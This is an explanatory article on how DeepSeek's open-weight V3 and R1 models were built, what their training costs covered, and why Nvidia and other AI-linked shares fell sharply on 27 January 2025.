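# Open-weight and local AI as a cause of sudden market shifts: DeepSeek and after

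## What open-weight and local AI are, and what investors expected in early 2025

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download and run. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Local AI means running such a model on hardware that the user owns or controls, such as a laptop or a company's servers. Investors became concerned about both in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published an open-weight model called R1 and, a week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company had before. Some later releases also coincided with falling share prices, most notably the July 2026 release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

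The reason a free download can move a chipmaker's share price depends on how companies make and run models, and on who pays for the computing.

### Training, inference and tokens

The model behind a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is called a weight, and a large model has hundreds of billions of weights. Training sets their values. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage in which developers run enormous amounts of text and other data through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations in parallel. A second stage needs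 less computing and refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems.

Inference means running a finished model to produce output. A developer pays for training before it sells anything, and for inference each time it handles a request. Developers usually charge businesses for inference by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word or part of one. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists the prices businesses faced at the start of 2025. OpenAI charged $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, its general-purpose model, and $15 and $60 for o1-preview, its model for harder problems.

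At those rates, a 1,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer cost 1.25 cents on GPT-4o and 7.5 cents on o1-preview. The gap was wider in practice because o1-preview was a reasoning model, which generated intermediate steps before its answer, and OpenAI charged for those steps as output. With 5,000 tokens of steps, the same question would have cost 37.5 cents. Because of these steps, reasoning models need more computing each time someone uses them, and Bengio and colleagues add that they also need more during training.

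### Closed models, hosts and local deployment

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights. The user types into a chat page, or a program sends text through the developer's interface, and an answer comes back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) gives ChatGPT, used through a browser, as an example. It stresses that the procedure between question and answer is hidden and may involve several models, with further processing before and after them.

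An open-weight model comes with its weights and enough code to run them. It may not be open source in the programmer's sense, because most developers keep their training data and training code private, and some attach conditions to the licence. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall weights once it has released them. This matters more for markets than whether the model is open source, because the developer can stop publishing new models but cannot withdraw an old one or raise its price.

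Few users of open-weight models need to download anything. Companies known as hosts run the models on their own machines and sell access by the token. To a customer, the service looks much like a closed one, except that the same model is available elsewhere. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of such services in the last quarter of 2025, found that hosts listed fairly similar prices for a given model but differed considerably in speed, the length of text they accepted and error handling.

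An open-weight model can run locally or on a provider's servers. According to *State of AI* (2026), open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many different models, by late 2025. All of that traffic ran on providers' machines, so the figure leaves out models people ran on their own. Local use is much harder to count because people can run a model privately without reporting it, and download counts don't show whether anyone used the files. But the strongest open-weight models run mostly in data centres because they are so large. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights, which fill 671 gigabytes of memory even at one byte per weight, while an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32. Smaller models fit on a laptop, and some companies run large ones on servers they own. Others rent bare machines from a cloud company and install the weights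 there, so they control the software but don't own the chips.

### Who pays whom

In *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), two economists at the Bank for International Settlements, describe AI as a chain of layers, each with its own market structure. Chipmakers are at one end. Nvidia designs the GPUs that most developers use and pays TSMC, in Taiwan, to manufacture them. The economists put Nvidia's share of the market at over 90 per cent and its gross margin at over 70 per cent. Nvidia has rivals, but programmers have built their tools around its software platform, CUDA, which works only with Nvidia's chips.

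Nvidia's largest customers are data-centre owners. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold nearly three-quarters of the market for cloud computing, the renting out of computing power over the internet. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent that power to train and run their models. They sell access to the models to application companies, which build and sell products such as coding assistants and customer-service chatbots. Money passes from users through these companies to Nvidia, and in the long run what users pay has to cover the costs of every layer.

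Many of these companies work in several layers. Google designs chips, owns data centres, develops models and sells applications, while OpenAI sells its models and ChatGPT. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) finds that the largest AI firms account for a growing share of total stock-market value in their home economies, which include the United States, China, Taiwan, Korea and the Netherlands. News about AI can therefore move a national stock index.

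Cloud companies also invest in the model developers that buy their computing. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, examines the largest of these deals. It cites public reports that Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and that Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The contracts required the developers to spend a large part of the money on the investor's own cloud, which FTC staff call "circular spending". Investors' capital therefore funded some of the demand for computing in early 2025, ahead of any revenue from users, and that demand depended on those investors continuing to expect that revenue.

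Open weights change who receives the money:

| Way of using a model | Who runs it | Whom the user pays | What the developer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | The developer or a licensed partner | The developer, its partner or an application company | A price per token, a subscription or a share of sales |
| Open-weight model from a host | The host, in a data centre | The host or an application company | Usually nothing, unless it is also the host |
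| Local deployment | The user | Sellers of hardware and electricity | Usually nothing |

Each of these arrangements needs chips. A good free model directly threatens the revenue of competing developers, but it harms a chipmaker only if customers buy less computing overall or switch to another supplier.

### What investors assumed in mid-January 2025

Share prices before DeepSeek's release rested on the expectation that better models would need ever more chips, that only a few companies could afford them, and that US export controls would hold Chinese developers back. The evidence for this is partly indirect. Taboga infers from market commentary that analysts assumed in their models that training and running a leading AI model would cost a great deal, but that commentary came after prices fell and may reflect hindsight. Spending plans from the same month are better evidence because companies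 announced them before the fall.

On 3 January 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *The golden opportunity for American AI* that the company was on track to invest about $80 billion in AI data centres in the fiscal year ending that June, more than half of it in the United States. The trade publication CFO Dive reported that Microsoft had already nearly doubled its capital investment, to $20 billion, in the first quarter of that fiscal year, and that its finance chief expected further increases because of demand for cloud services and AI.

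A much larger plan followed on 21 January, the day after DeepSeek published R1. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company, Stargate, that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres and other infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, took financial responsibility and OpenAI ran operations. The other initial shareholders were the software and cloud company Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi, and Nvidia was among the technology partners. *What is the ‘Stargate’ AI project?* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle presented the plan at the White House. In a speech there, quoted by Just Security, President Trump spoke of "$500 billion at least". OpenAI's wording was more careful, giving $500 billion as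 an intended investment, and the full sum had not yet been secured. The plan nevertheless implied spending an average of $125 billion a year on computing for a single developer, over one and a half times what Microsoft planned to spend on AI data centres worldwide that year.

The most direct evidence of what analysts expected concerns Meta, the owner of Facebook. On 24 January, the last trading day before the fall, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced capital expenditure of $60–65 billion for 2025. Investing.com, in *Zuckerberg sees Meta 2025 Capex at $60bn to $65bn in 2025* (2025), put Wall Street's estimate at $51.3 billion. In its annual results five days later, Meta (2025) reported $39.23 billion for 2024. Analysts had therefore already expected growth of about 31 per cent, while Meta planned for 53 to 66 per cent. Meta also said that most of the money would go to its core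 business, so not all of it was a bet on ever larger models.

Past experience gave investors reason to accept such plans. Bengio and colleagues recount that for a decade, advances in AI had come largely from using more computing power in training. A single training run had come to cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Taboga cites estimates from Stanford University's AI Index of $79 million in computing costs for OpenAI's GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Some developers also reportedly had to wait months for AI chips, according to FTC staff. These costs and delays help explain why so few companies competed at the top. Gambacorta and Shreeti count over 300 foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models, but only a handful of firms producing them.

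Yet even $192 million is about a quarter of one per cent of what Microsoft planned to spend in a year. Companies also use data centres for experiments, later training runs and the daily requests of many millions of users. The value of Nvidia's shares depended on total demand from all these uses, so the cost of training any one model was at most a clue to that demand.

The belief about China rested on US policy. Since October 2022 the US government had restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips. If AI progress required ever more of those chips, a country without them would fall behind. Smith's post, written from inside the industry, said that American companies had better technology "from chips to AI models to software applications", and that China would find it hard to match American private investment. Smith was not neutral, since Microsoft wanted looser rules on its own exports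 of AI services, and he also worried a good deal about subsidised Chinese competition in developing countries. His confidence is weak evidence of what shareholders thought, but it is consistent with the prices they were paying.

OpenAI published its first language model, GPT-1, in full, before it and much of the industry turned to secrecy. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) traces the revival of open weights to Meta. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced Llama, a model whose weights it made available to approved researchers, and within about a week someone leaked them. That July Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Mistral in France and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China also released open-weight models. In 2024 Meta reported nearly 350 million downloads of Llama models.

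None of this had changed investors' view. Open-weight models tended to trail the best closed ones, as Björkegren notes, and Epoch AI (*Open-weight models*) still reported a lag in an analysis it updated in February 2025. Llama was also expensive to make. The $170 million estimate for Llama 3.1-405B is more than double the one for GPT-4, and Meta was among the largest buyers of AI chips. Until then, investors had known free weights mainly as the product of a company that spent heavily on computing.

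## What DeepSeek released and what its cost figures covered

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer set it up in 2023 and paid for its early work. In December 2024 DeepSeek published V3, a general-purpose model that competed with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 20 January 2025 it published R1, a reasoning model made by training V3 further. Anyone could download the weights of both models.

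DeepSeek's well-known figure of about $6 million is the computing cost of one training run. Running the whole laboratory cost far more, and the figure had little to do with the price customers paid to use the model. Investors noticed how little the models seemed to cost, but commentary often mixed up these three amounts.

### How V3 saved computing

V3 is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the weights. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 61 layers, which process a token one after another. In an ordinary model, each layer contains a large block of weights that every token uses. In all but the first three layers of V3, DeepSeek replaced this block with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One of them, the shared expert, handles every token. Each layer chooses among the other 256 as follows:

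1. It compares the token's current representation, a list of 7,168 numbers, with a reference list for each of the 256 experts, and gives each expert a score.
2. It picks the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. It runs the token through those eight and the shared expert.
4. It adds up the results, counting the higher-scoring experts more heavily, and passes the sum to the next layer.

Epoch AI, in *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, calculates that the 256 optional experts in each of those 58 layers together hold about 653 billion of V3's 671 billion weights. Each token uses one in 32 of these experts, or about 20 billion weights. It also uses most of the other 18 billion, which brings the total close to the 37 billion that DeepSeek reports.

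Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each weight used and each token of training text. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A model that used all 671 billion weights for every token would have needed 18 times as many. It would probably also have performed better, so the reduction in computation at equal quality is probably less than 18-fold.

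The design also has drawbacks. All 671 billion weights still have to fit in memory, and they sit on many different chips, so tokens have to travel between chips in almost every layer. Epoch AI estimates that one leg of this traffic could have taken over 11 days if it had all gone over the slow links between machines, and that all of it could have taken longer than the 55-day main training run. DeepSeek reduced the problem by sending each token to experts on at most four machines and by moving data while the chips were calculating. It also adjusted the choice of experts after each training step so that none was overloaded. Epoch AI estimates that the chips still ran at only about 23 per cent of their theoretical speed.

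The second large saving came from using less precise numbers. Developers commonly train models with numbers of 16 bits or more, but DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplication with 8 bits, which in theory doubles the speed and also saves memory. However, 8 bits can represent only 256 different values. If a group of numbers contains one very large value, the scale has to stretch to include it, and the small values get rounded to zero. DeepSeek therefore gave a separate scale to each small group of numbers (128 at a time for the data passing through the model), so that an extreme value reduces precision only in its own group. It also moved running totals into 32-bit form after every 128 multiplications and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the error with 16-bit training.

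These techniques built on earlier work. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) traces mixtures of experts in language models back to Google's GShard in 2020, and notes that DeepSeek had described its own version in January 2024. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, adds that leading US laboratories had been training with 8-bit numbers for some time. DeepSeek's achievement was to make the techniques work together in a very large model, on chips with slow connections, and to publish how it had done so.

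### How reinforcement learning turned V3 into R1

V3 could already solve some hard mathematical problems, but not reliably. DeepSeek improved it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which DeepSeek first used to make an experimental model called R1-Zero. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, most of which had answers that a program could check. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a further reward for using the required format.

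The training method then compared each answer with the other 15. It subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right, and the format reward is ignored, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. DeepSeek changed the weights to make answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, while limiting how much the model could change in each update. Comparing answers within a group removed the need for a second model, usually about as large as the first, which an older method uses to predict rewards.

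If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. This is one reason the method needs a good starting model, and why Epoch AI thinks most of the difficulty in making R1 was in building V3.

After 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers had grown much longer because it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. DeepSeek had not given it worked examples of this behaviour, although V3's original training text contained much mathematics and code, some of it with reasoning.

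R1-Zero, however, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, was hard to read, and did badly at tasks such as general writing. DeepSeek went back to V3 and trained it on several thousand readable solutions, then applied reinforcement learning again with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and trained V3 on all of them. A last round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded helpful and harmless answers as well as correct ones, produced R1. These stages raised the AIME score only from 77.9 to 79.8 per cent, but they raised the score on AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model follows general instructions, from 24.7 to 87.6.

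Others soon showed that this kind of training worked outside DeepSeek. Mercer and colleagues describe an experiment, published five days after R1, in which researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology trained a model with 7 billion weights on only 8,000 mathematical problems and raised its AIME score from 16.7 to 33.3 per cent. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1. Kimi k1.5 also used reinforcement learning and, by Moonshot's own account, scored 77.5 per cent on AIME, but R1 got nearly all the attention.

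### How good R1 was and what it cost to use

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December 2024. The table gives the scores for a selection of tests, in per cent:

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
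| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1 | 47.0 |

Epoch AI counts 11 tests with scores for both R1 and o1, and finds o1 ahead on six. DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China and took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports, so the two models were not tested under identical conditions. Epoch AI suspected that o1 was still slightly better overall, because developers tend to publish the tests that suit them. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, offers some outside evidence in R1's favour. On 24 January, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

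The claim that R1 roughly matched o1 at mathematics and programming puzzles has therefore held up, though R1 did not match o1 at recalling facts. Patel and colleagues note that OpenAI had already shown results from o3, which was considerably stronger than o1.

R1 differed from o1 much more in price than in quality. Taboga gives R1's launch price as $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. The example question that cost 37.5 cents on o1-preview would have cost about 1.4 cents on R1. Even GPT-4o, which did not reason at length, cost over four times as much per token as R1. Analysts at S&P Global expected the lower price to let organisations afford reasoning models for more tasks.

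Most of the 27-fold price gap probably reflected profit margins. Epoch AI thinks that DeepSeek sold R1 at close to the cost of running it, while OpenAI charged a large markup. Patel and colleagues also believe that DeepSeek sold at cost, to win customers. Neither had access to the companies' accounts, so these are informed guesses. A model stores data about all the text so far as it writes, and Patel and colleagues estimate that V3's design cut this data by about 93 per cent compared with the standard design. This made R1 cheaper to run, but efficiency alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Patel and colleagues also point out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1. However, Google had published only three test scores for it.

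These prices are not evidence of what training cost, because a developer can charge high prices to try to recover that money or give the model away, as DeepSeek did with the weights.

### What the training runs cost

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under the first US export rules, with the same computing power but slower connections to other chips. The US government banned its export in October 2023. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* (2025), Nvidia has confirmed that it delivered the H800s used for R1 before the ban.

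The 2,048 chips took 3.7 days to process each trillion tokens, which comes to about 180,000 chip-hours. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that makes 2.664 million. DeepSeek added two shorter stages and multiplied the total by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. It later did the same sum for R1:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
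| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final training as an assistant | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| R1 total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $2 is an assumption, and at $4 an hour V3 would have cost $11 million. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, according to Patel and colleagues, so the figure is an estimate of what the chips would have cost to rent and does not correspond to a bill that anyone paid. DeepSeek said plainly in the V3 report that it had left out earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The figure also omits:

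- Earlier training runs that failed or came to nothing. The final run itself went smoothly, and DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier version of the weights.
- Salaries for its researchers and engineers, of whom it had about 150 employees' worth in early 2025.
- The purchase of the chips, except for the share that a rent would cover. Hopper chips, the family to which the H800 belongs, cost roughly $20,000 each on the estimates below, so 2,048 of them would have cost about $41 million.
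- The cost of an earlier reasoning model in the R1 series, whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's final training. That stage took only 5,000 chip-hours, which is unlikely to have covered making the earlier model too.

The R1 figure appeared in September 2025, when the journal Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper. It was DeepSeek's first estimate of R1's cost, as CTV News noted in *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* (2025). Headlines like that one could easily mislead, because the $294,000 covers only the cost of turning V3, DeepSeek's existing base model, into R1. Scientific American reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) that this sum came on top of the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. Using the more exact figure of $5.58 million for V3, the total is $5.87 million. The $294,000 also excludes DeepSeek's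 tests of the method on a smaller model with older A100 chips.

For V3, the evidence goes against some commentators' suspicion that DeepSeek understated its costs. Epoch AI calculated how much arithmetic it takes to train a model of this design and compared it with what 2,048 H800s could do in 55 days. The chips could have finished the job at 23 per cent of their theoretical speed, an ordinary rate. Epoch AI thought the number of chip-hours was, if anything, high. Outsiders can count the model's weights, but the calculation also depends on DeepSeek's figure for the amount of training text, which they cannot check.

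There is less evidence about R1. Patel and colleagues suggested in January 2025 that DeepSeek had not disclosed how much computing R1 took because the amount would reveal that the company had more chips than its story implied. The figures DeepSeek later published, 512 chips for under 12 days, do not support that suspicion, but they are self-reported, and peer reviewers do not normally audit a company's computing records. Before DeepSeek published its figures, Epoch AI had estimated that the same work cost about $1 million. That estimate was the right order of magnitude, but partly by luck, because Epoch AI had assumed about 65,000 answers per training step and DeepSeek reported 512.

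OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek got some of its training data from OpenAI's models. If it did, OpenAI paid for part of the work. DeepSeek says that its web data contained many answers from OpenAI's models but that it did not add them on purpose.

### What the laboratory spent

Patel and colleagues objected mainly to how others used the $6 million figure. They compared this to treating the cost of one part as the cost of the whole product. By their estimate, DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They put the total cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million, and were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. V3's training run would have used about 4 per cent of those chips.

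Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* a few days after Nvidia's shares fell. He accepted DeepSeek's $6 million figure for the sake of argument, but said that both DeepSeek and American companies had far more chips than they used for their best-known models, because they also needed chips to develop ideas and try other models. He valued 50,000 Hopper chips at about $1 billion and concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of US AI labs.

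Amodei took his figures for DeepSeek's chips from reports of SemiAnalysis's estimate and warned that they might be wrong, so the two accounts are not independent. The estimate also covers machines that High-Flyer used for trading, so not all of the $1.6 billion was for AI. The firm number is the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek itself reported. Whether DeepSeek had 50,000 chips or half as many, it spent months developing and testing its methods before the final run, and a company could not have produced V3 with $6 million alone. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

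Still, even by the largest estimate, DeepSeek spent far less than the biggest American companies. Its servers, worth $1.6 billion and bought over several years, amount to 2 per cent of the $80 billion that Microsoft planned to spend on AI data centres in one year. Microsoft serves far more customers, so the comparison is a poor guide to research costs, but it does show why correcting the $6 million figure did not settle every doubt about American spending plans.

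The confusion persisted into September 2025, when The Decoder reported that outside estimates of V3's cost ran from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. A range that wide suggests that the estimates included different expenses.

### Whether V3 was unusually cheap

Amodei also argued that V3 cost about what one should have expected. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, and he guessed that the cost of a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the leading American models, nine to twelve months earlier for "a few $10M's", so on that trend an equally good model should have cost three or four times less by the end of 2024. Amodei judged V3 to be somewhat worse than Sonnet, by enough to halve the expected cost again. V3 would therefore be on trend if it cost about eight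 times less than Sonnet. Eight times V3's $5.576 million is about $45 million, which fits his description of what Sonnet cost.

Each step in this calculation is rough, and Anthropic has not published the exact cost of Sonnet. The result is also sensitive to the assumed rate of progress. Amodei mentions that his team's 2020 estimate was 1.68 times a year, counting only better algorithms. At that rate, a model like V3 should have cost about a third as much as Sonnet, and V3 would have been well ahead of the trend. Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, since he ran a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls. But Epoch AI, which did not sell models, reached a similar view. It attributed V3's advantage over Meta's older Llama models to ordinary progress in algorithms, and guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories in efficiency.

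V3 looks far more impressive beside Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that Llama took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, 11 times as many chip-hours as V3, and performed no better. A fourfold annual improvement would account for less than a factor of two over the five months between the releases. Some of the ratios then in circulation were well above 11. Dividing Stanford's estimate of $170 million for Llama by DeepSeek's $5.576 million gives 30, and Mercer and colleagues repeat a claim that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. The Stanford estimate does not use DeepSeek's rate of $2 per chip-hour, at which Llama's training would have cost about $62 million.

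V3 was thus much cheaper to train than the best-known open-weight model, but perhaps no cheaper than one would expect from the best closed models. Meta had published Llama's chip-hours, but Anthropic didn't give even a rough cost for Sonnet until after share prices fell. Investors who relied on public figures therefore had good reason to find V3 surprising, more than people inside the leading laboratories did. Amodei thought that V3, not R1, was the real innovation and should have drawn attention when it came out. DeepSeek had published the V3 report, with the $5.576 million figure on its fifth page, a month before the markets reacted.

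## How the release led to a record one-day loss for Nvidia

Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent on Monday 27 January 2025, a month after the V3 cost estimate was published and a week after R1 was released. The shares had risen over the week of R1's release. An explanation of the fall has to account for this delay as well as the size of the loss.

### From the V3 report to the rebound

The main events were:

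- 26 December 2024: DeepSeek published the V3 report, with its cost estimate.
- Monday 20 January 2025: DeepSeek released R1. US stock markets did not open that day because of a public holiday.
- Tuesday 21 January: OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate. Shares in SoftBank and Oracle rose sharply that week.
- Friday 24 January: Meta announced its spending plans, and R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena. In the afternoon Jeffrey Emanuel, a former investment analyst in Brooklyn, began writing "The Short Case for Nvidia Stock", an essay on why investors might bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price.
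- Saturday 25 January: Emanuel finished the essay in the early hours. It had 35 readers at first, and then began to spread on social media.
- Sunday 26 January: DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.
- Monday 27 January: AI-related shares fell in Tokyo, then in Europe and New York. Nvidia opened about 12.5 per cent down and closed 17 per cent down.
- Tuesday 28 January: Nvidia rose by about 9 per cent.

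The rebound still left Nvidia about 10 per cent below its price on Friday. Confino (2025) reported that day, in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, that many on Wall Street thought investors had overreacted. But the shares fell much lower in April, after President Trump announced broad new tariffs, and did not close above their 24 January price again until June 2025. A year after the DeepSeek fall, Nvidia was worth nearly $5 trillion, according to Fintool, a company that sells AI tools for investment research. It had been worth about $3.5 trillion just before the fall.

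### What fell and what rose on 27 January

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts Nvidia's loss at about $589 billion. Nvidia also held the previous record for any company, set in September 2024, when it lost $279 billion according to Lu in *$279B*. The company's size accounts for much of the scale of these losses. The 17 per cent fall was Nvidia's worst in percentage terms since the market crash of early 2020, but smaller companies fall that much in a day fairly often.

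The table gives closing changes for some of the companies that investors associated with AI:

| Group | Changes on 27 January, in per cent |
|---|---|
| Chip designers | Broadcom −17.4, Nvidia −17.0, AMD −6.4 |
| Power companies and their suppliers | Vistra −28.3, GE Vernova −21.5, Constellation Energy −20.8 |
| Cloud companies | Alphabet (Google) −4.2, Microsoft −2.1, Amazon +0.2 |
| Other large US technology companies | Meta +1.9, Apple +3.3 |
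| Chinese technology companies | Tencent +1.4, Alibaba +2.9 |

TSMC, a chip manufacturer, and Oracle, a partner in Stargate, were each down about 15 per cent by mid-afternoon, according to McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*. SoftBank lost 8.3 per cent in Tokyo. An Associated Press report in the Milwaukee Independent said this brought SoftBank's shares close to their price before the Stargate announcement, so part of the loss cancelled the previous week's gain.

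Most stocks outside AI rose that day. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 1.5 per cent, although 351 of its members rose. The index weights companies by market value, so a few very large losses outweighed many small gains. The Dow Jones index, which gives technology companies less weight, rose 0.7 per cent.

Some power companies fell even further than chipmakers because investors had bought them as a bet on data centres. Vistra and Constellation were among the ten best performers in the S&P 500 in 2024, as McKenna points out, and Constellation had said it would restart a reactor at Three Mile Island to supply Microsoft. Hansen and Alpert (2025) found in *AI Stock Rout* that Southern, Duke Energy and American Electric Power all rose. Investors therefore sold the electricity companies whose share prices depended most on AI, rather than the whole sector.

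Cheaper AI might leave cloud companies with more data centres than they needed, but it might also cut their costs and bring in customers. Dan Romanoff, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, expected lower costs and more customers, and told Hansen and Alpert that the firm would not change its valuations of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. Apple earns most of its money from devices and Meta from advertising, and both would gain from cheaper models to put into their products. Meta's shares rose despite the spending plans it had announced on Friday.

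### How news about costs becomes a price change

A share is worth what investors expect it to pay them in future, less a discount for having to wait and for the risk. Suppose a company will pay D dollars per share next year, in dividends or by buying back shares, and that this amount will then grow at a rate g every year. If investors require a return of r, and r is greater than g, the share is worth

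D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + … = D/(r − g)

A share that is expected to pay $1 next year, with payouts growing 6 per cent a year, is worth 1/0.04, or $25, to investors who require a 10 per cent return. If they cut their growth forecast to 5.2 per cent, it is worth 1/0.048, or $20.83, which is 17 per cent less. Next year's payout is unchanged, and the payout ten years later is only about 7 per cent lower than under the old forecast, so most of the loss comes from payouts further in the future.

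The effect is stronger for companies whose value depends more on growth. With a required return of 8 per cent, the same cut in the forecast lowers the price by 29 per cent, from $50 to $35.71. Nvidia was growing much too fast for a constant-growth formula to describe, but the formula still shows how a share can lose a sixth of its value with no change in this year's sales.

A share price can also fall this far without investors being sure that the company is worth less. If they come to see a one-in-three chance that it is worth half as much as they thought, its expected value falls by about 17 per cent.

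News about DeepSeek's training costs could lower the growth forecast. Javier Correonero, another Morningstar analyst, said in Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble on China’s DeepSeek AI Advances* that the case for investing in AI suppliers had been that more spending led to better models. If a laboratory could make a leading model with far fewer chips, other laboratories could copy its methods and buy fewer chips too. Nvidia's sales would then grow more slowly, unless customers used the savings to train more models or run them more often. Analysts disagreed on the day of the loss about whether they would, and this is the weakest point in the argument. Brian Colello of Morningstar told Hansen and Alpert that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply and that technology companies would keep buying all they could get.

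Colello kept his estimate of Nvidia's value at $130 a share. The stock was over $140 on Friday and below $120 on Monday evening, so by his estimate it went from about 10 per cent too expensive to about 10 per cent too cheap in one trading day.

*The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia* (Willison, 2025) lists the four advantages that Emanuel thought protected Nvidia: reliable driver software, the CUDA platform, fast connections between chips, and profits large enough to pay for more research than its rivals could afford. In his essay, Emanuel argued that several of these were weakening. Customers such as Alphabet were designing their own chips, competitors such as AMD and Cerebras were improving, and developers might run short of good training data. DeepSeek's efficiency was one more reason to doubt that Nvidia could keep its profits so high. He told MarketWatch, a financial news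 site, that a company with a couple of exceptional years ahead of it should not trade at 30 times its earnings. The formula supports this, since at a required return of 10 per cent, $1 a year for only three years is worth about $2.50, a tenth of the $25 in the first example.

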